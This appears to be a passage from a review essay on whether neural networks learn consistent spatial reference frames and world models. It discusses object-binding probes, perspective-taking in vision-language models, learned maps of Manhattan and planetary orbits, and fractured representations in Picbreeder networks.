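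XFactor is good evidence that gradient descent can find a usable code for camera pose without built-in formulas for rotation or perspective. But its designers specified which pairs of images share a camera movement, and chose the masks and the single starting frame to rule out unwanted solutions. The evidence is also uneven, since XFactor's transfer score was only 14.6 on a set of videos of single objects.

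### Which patches belong to the same object

A network has to determine which parts of an image belong to a cup before it can place the handle in the cup's coordinates. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict from the activity of two image patches whether the patches belong to the same object. Probes that multiplied features of one patch by features of the other performed best, ahead of probes that only added the features.

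Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. The table gives the best layer of each model:

| Training method | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2: give matching outputs for altered views of the same image | 90.2% |
| Classify images using human labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP: match images to their captions | 82.9% |
| MAE: fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives. Matching altered views, for example, favours features that stay with an object when the view changes. But the models' training images also differed, so the objective may not be the only cause.

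In a test picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them as the same kind of thing. Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's activity that the probe used and shuffled it among the image's patches. This raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that the signal helps with the task the network was trained on. This conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that the probe cleanly separated the signal from the patches' other features.

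Two patches from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without recognising whole objects. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) measured the effect of distance in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. A probe gave two patches of the same large object a 0.74 probability of belonging together when they were less than 3 patches apart, but only 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. Three kinds of probe showed the same decline. Singal notes that some decline is expected because nearby patches look alike.

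The signal that remains at long distances partly reflects the object's class. The probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. This was about twice the gap for a simple comparison of the patches' features.

Singal also found that the probe groups a part, such as a mug's handle, with the whole mug. This grouping is useful for a reference frame, but a reference frame also needs the handle's position within the mug. Neither study tested whether the models represent such positions.

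### Left of the camera or left of the man?

Researchers can test directly whether vision-language models can switch reference frames by asking them questions about images. For example, if a man in a photograph faces the camera, a bag on the left of the picture is on his right. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, by 14.8 percent on viewer-centred questions, but slightly raised it on questions about someone else's point of view.

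The paper attributes this to the training data, in which captions rarely specify whose left is meant. If so, keeping the two frames apart does little to lower a model's loss.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 open models pictures of a card with a toy monkey behind it and asked what the monkey sees. If the card read "81", the right answer was "18". The models picked the right answer from four options 9 percent of the time on average, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. About 76 percent of their answers matched the camera's view.

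In a follow-up, 24 of the models recognised 90.4 percent of the time that the monkey's view was different. But when asked only about rotating the text, they were right 26.1 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can't combine the two skills, but rotation alone was too hard for most of them.

The answer key is also questionable. It rotates each string 180 degrees, so "d" becomes "p", which is right for a card lying flat between two viewers. But the cards in the pictures stand upright, and a see-through card viewed from behind would show "d" as "b". This makes the exact scores less meaningful, though the models still clearly tend to answer from the camera's view.

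Tests of newer models are more encouraging, though they include none of the leading models released in late 2026. *AlloSpatial* (2026) gave three large commercial models a tool that supplies a viewpoint-independent map of the scene. On MindCube, a test that requires imagining a scene from new positions, the map raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.7 points, Gemini 3 Pro's by 6.5 and Claude 4.6 Opus's by 14.4. Most of the improvement came in tasks such as route planning and judging directions from another viewpoint. This suggests that the models had incomplete maps of their own or didn't fully use them, although the tool may also have corrected mistakes in reading the images.

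How researchers ask the question can matter more than which model they choose. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested a related bias, the tendency to treat things higher in a picture as farther away. GPT-5.2 got 61.3 percent of answers right by default and 95.3 percent with step-by-step reasoning switched on. In the Director Task, a model follows instructions from a director who can see only some of the objects. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) cites an experiment with nine models in which correct moves rose from 12.0 to 59.3 percent when the models were first asked which blocks the director could see. A model can therefore have the information it needs to use another person's reference frame and still answer from its own by default.

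Designers can also train models to switch reference frames. *LeRF* (2026) describes training a model to decide whether a question needs another frame and, if so, to write down that frame's origin and axes before answering. This improved the model's scores on several tests of perspective taking, but the frame was a training target.

*SpatialOPSD* (2026) instead trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions from a system that writes and runs code to solve spatial problems. The model's average score on MindCube and a test of switching viewpoints rose from 45.9 to 51.9, higher than GPT-5's. The system that produced the solutions scored 57.3 using its tools, while the trained model answered in a single pass without any. As with parity, training on intermediate steps moved part of the calculation into the network's weights.

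## Accurate predictions without a consistent frame (from 2024)

Vision-language models that answer from the wrong viewpoint are easy to detect because their answers are wrong. But a network can do its usual task almost perfectly without a consistent reference frame, so its accuracy on that task doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers have looked for such cases by giving networks unfamiliar tasks and by comparing networks that behave identically.

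### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest route between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the compass direction of every step. The compass directions supplied the axes of a world-centred frame, but arbitrary symbols represented the intersections, so the transformer had to learn from the routes how the intersections connect.

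For new pairs of start and destination, 97 percent of the model's routes were the shortest possible. The turn it ranked highest was almost always legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss that the model isn't tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

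They therefore designed two tests of what the model predicts further ahead. In the first, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, as when one driver goes north and then east around a block and another goes east and then north. A model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. In the second, the routes lead to different situations, and the model should allow continuations that are possible in only one of them after that route but not after the other. A model allows a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1 percent.

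| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one route but not the other. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean the model treats the two routes as unrelated.

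The researchers also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever a route fitted them, and added a new street only when the model made an impossible turn. The maps contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have to pass above the surrounding streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The drawings show what the routes imply rather than something stored in the network, which may contain no single map.

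Detours showed how the lack of a consistent frame hurt navigation. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99 percent of the time without detours, 69 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of replacement, and 8 percent when the chance was 10 percent. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at 1 percent roughly a third of such routes would include a detour, and a single detour was apparently often enough to make the model fail.

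### Why random routes helped

The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half its turns were replaced at random, and 74 percent when three quarters were. Scale is probably not the main reason it did better than the shortest-path model, although it had about 17 times as many weights and trained on 91 million routes rather than 2.9 million. The model trained with simulated traffic was just as large and trained on 31 million routes, yet it did about as badly on both tests as the shortest-path model.

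Variety in the training data is a better explanation. On a random walk, as in Othello-GPT's random games, any legal move may come next, so learning even the streets that shortest routes rarely use improves prediction. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on the first test after training on random games and 0.00 after training on championship games. The comparison between route models somewhat favours random training, since detours and the routes in the two tests resemble random walks. Even so, the random-walk model failed the first test half the time, and its implied map was also impossible.

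### Teaching a network something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what trained networks learn from further examples. If a network organises its inputs by position and learns something new about one position from a few examples, it should apply this to every sequence of moves that ends there.

Their simplest test used a line of five positions, where the possible moves were left, right and stay. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2. After training networks to predict the next move, the researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked the predictions for other sequences. Sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and sequences that end at different positions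 should often get different labels.

On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the line got longer. All the networks had chosen only legal moves, but that is a weak test, since staying put is always legal.

Part of the problem was that the networks tended to merge positions with the same legal moves, such as the three in the middle of the line. They did the same with Othello boards. Their earlier training was still useful. A transformer that had already been trained on Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time when fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch.

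### Planets without Newton's law

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

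where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The transformer also did poorly when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities.

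As a check, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses and positions. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time, which shows that the search works. But the method was given quantities that the transformer had to infer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the transformer's knowledge of the law.

The training task didn't require forces either. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse, as Johannes Kepler described before Newton. A network can predict every position by fitting the ellipse and continuing along it.

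*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that transformers do this, and traced part of the earlier failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary symbol, so the transformer had to learn the order of the bins. In the published model, linear probes recovered the coordinates from these symbols with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud.

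In smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues measured how well this order emerged. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error, 1 − R², by about 2.5, while doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Giving each symbol more than about eight dimensions barely helped. With 7,000 bins, more data also helped less at the largest dataset sizes. Gradient descent can learn the order of a coordinate from arbitrary symbols, but dividing the coordinate into more bins takes much more data.

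They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors in these predictions built up until planets flew off or fell into the sun, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. What the networks encoded now depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
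| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

For example, an object that moves from 10 to 12 in one time unit, with an acceleration of −1, will next be at about 2 × 12 − 10 − 1 = 13. With 100 positions, a network can fit the whole ellipse, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate predictions. The loss was therefore lower with Kepler's description whenever the network had enough history to use it.

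This reply changes how to interpret the original failure, because a network without Newton's law may still have a consistent description of the orbits. But the designers gave the network a strong hint by limiting its history, and this works here partly because the sun's mass is always the same. In Vafa and colleagues' data the mass varied, so two positions would not determine the next one. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which show that a network encodes forces but not that it would use them in a new task.

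### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The researchers could see everything the network computes by plotting each hidden unit's activity at every pixel as another picture.

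The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks behind the pictures, and gradually added units. Nobody set a target, but one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The new drawing looked identical to the original.

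The two networks' hidden units differed. The evolved network had patterns symmetric about the skull's midline in its early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no such symmetry until its output layer.

The midline, x = 0, works like the axis of an object-centred frame. For example, a unit that computes exp(−x²) has an activity of 0.91 at both x = 0.3 and x = −0.3. Anything later units compute from this activity alone is the same on both sides, so the network can draw both eyes from one stored description of an eye.

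Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means information about one thing is split into separate, redundant pieces, such as two unrelated ways of drawing an eye. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other. When the researchers changed single weights in the evolved network, the skull's mouth opened or an eye winked, but the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

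They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images and for ReLU networks. Equally good codes can use different axes, so they also examined principal components and changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised.

These results show that low loss doesn't guarantee a tidy representation, but they are weak evidence of how often large networks are untidy. The training data included every pixel of one picture, so the network never had to generalise. Drawing two eyes separately gives the same loss as drawing one eye and reusing it. The target pictures also came from networks that already had a neat solution, and the people who chose them may have favoured symmetry.

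Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a skull, and later networks inherited it. They cite an earlier study in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm was set to reproduce Picbreeder images directly, without human choices, and produced much more bloated networks. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than whether gradient descent or evolution is used to reach it.

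The argument is weaker for language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. More training may have produced one general method of adding, or it may have just covered more cases, and we can't tell which from the right answers alone.

### Helping gradient descent find the neater network

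Later experiments changed the wiring or the loss. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's pattern of connections and retrained the other weights. Some hidden units became symmetric, though the result was less orderly than the original. In a second experiment, they repeatedly removed units that duplicated others from a dense network. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns.

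Each network's score came from changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same size, while the paper's method scored above zero on all three test images. The score peaked at a different depth for each image and fell in shallower or deeper networks, so making a network bigger didn't reliably raise its score.

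Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network trained to compress the main network's activity. For a picture of a butterfly, it compressed each hidden unit's pattern into two numbers and reconstructed the pattern from them. The main network's loss included the reconstruction error, which favoured regular patterns. The second network trained only on the parts it already reconstructed best, so that it wouldn't adapt to the irregular ones. The butterfly network's hidden units became visibly more regular, although nobody had specified symmetry.

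The method also sped up generalisation on division modulo 97. A transformer trained with both the method and weight decay needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise as one trained with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight runs. This counts only the transformer's own steps, and the second network adds computation to each one.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that when vision-language models replaced Picbreeder's human users, the resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but did not have neat controls for features such as the eyes and mouth.

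*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that ordinary training favours separate factors in transformers, even when they have room for a joint code. In one of its test settings, the joint code varies in 242 dimensions and the factored code in 10. Five independent quantities with three possible values each would give these numbers, because the probabilities of all 243 combinations have 242 degrees of freedom, while five separate sets of probabilities have two each. Such data contain many combinations of the same factors, unlike the skull.

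### Do larger models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They suggest that the models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". If training usually produced arbitrary patchworks, one might instead expect different models to organise the same data differently.

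One of their measures compares nearest neighbours. For example, a vision model might place ten pictures closest to a picture of a cup, while a language model places ten captions closest to that picture's caption. If three of the pictures match three of the captions, the overlap for the cup is 30 percent. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the general principle that two models count as aligned if they place similar items close together.

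This kind of agreement doesn't show that models share a reference frame. Rotating all of a model's axes together leaves the neighbours unchanged, and the measure ignores how the model computes its representation. Two models could both place cups near mugs even if neither can predict where the handle will be after the cup turns.

The evidence for convergence also depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some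 of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which arise more easily in larger representations.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects Huh and colleagues' explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations cannot converge on them. Huh and colleagues' more specific proposal is that the product of two items' vectors should match

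log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))),

where P(a, b) is how often events a and b occur together. This is close to the word-count score that Karkada and colleagues used to explain maps and calendars in word vectors. Models trained on different records of the same world could therefore agree on which things go together, and even on a rough map, without learning the same way to calculate a position or a route.
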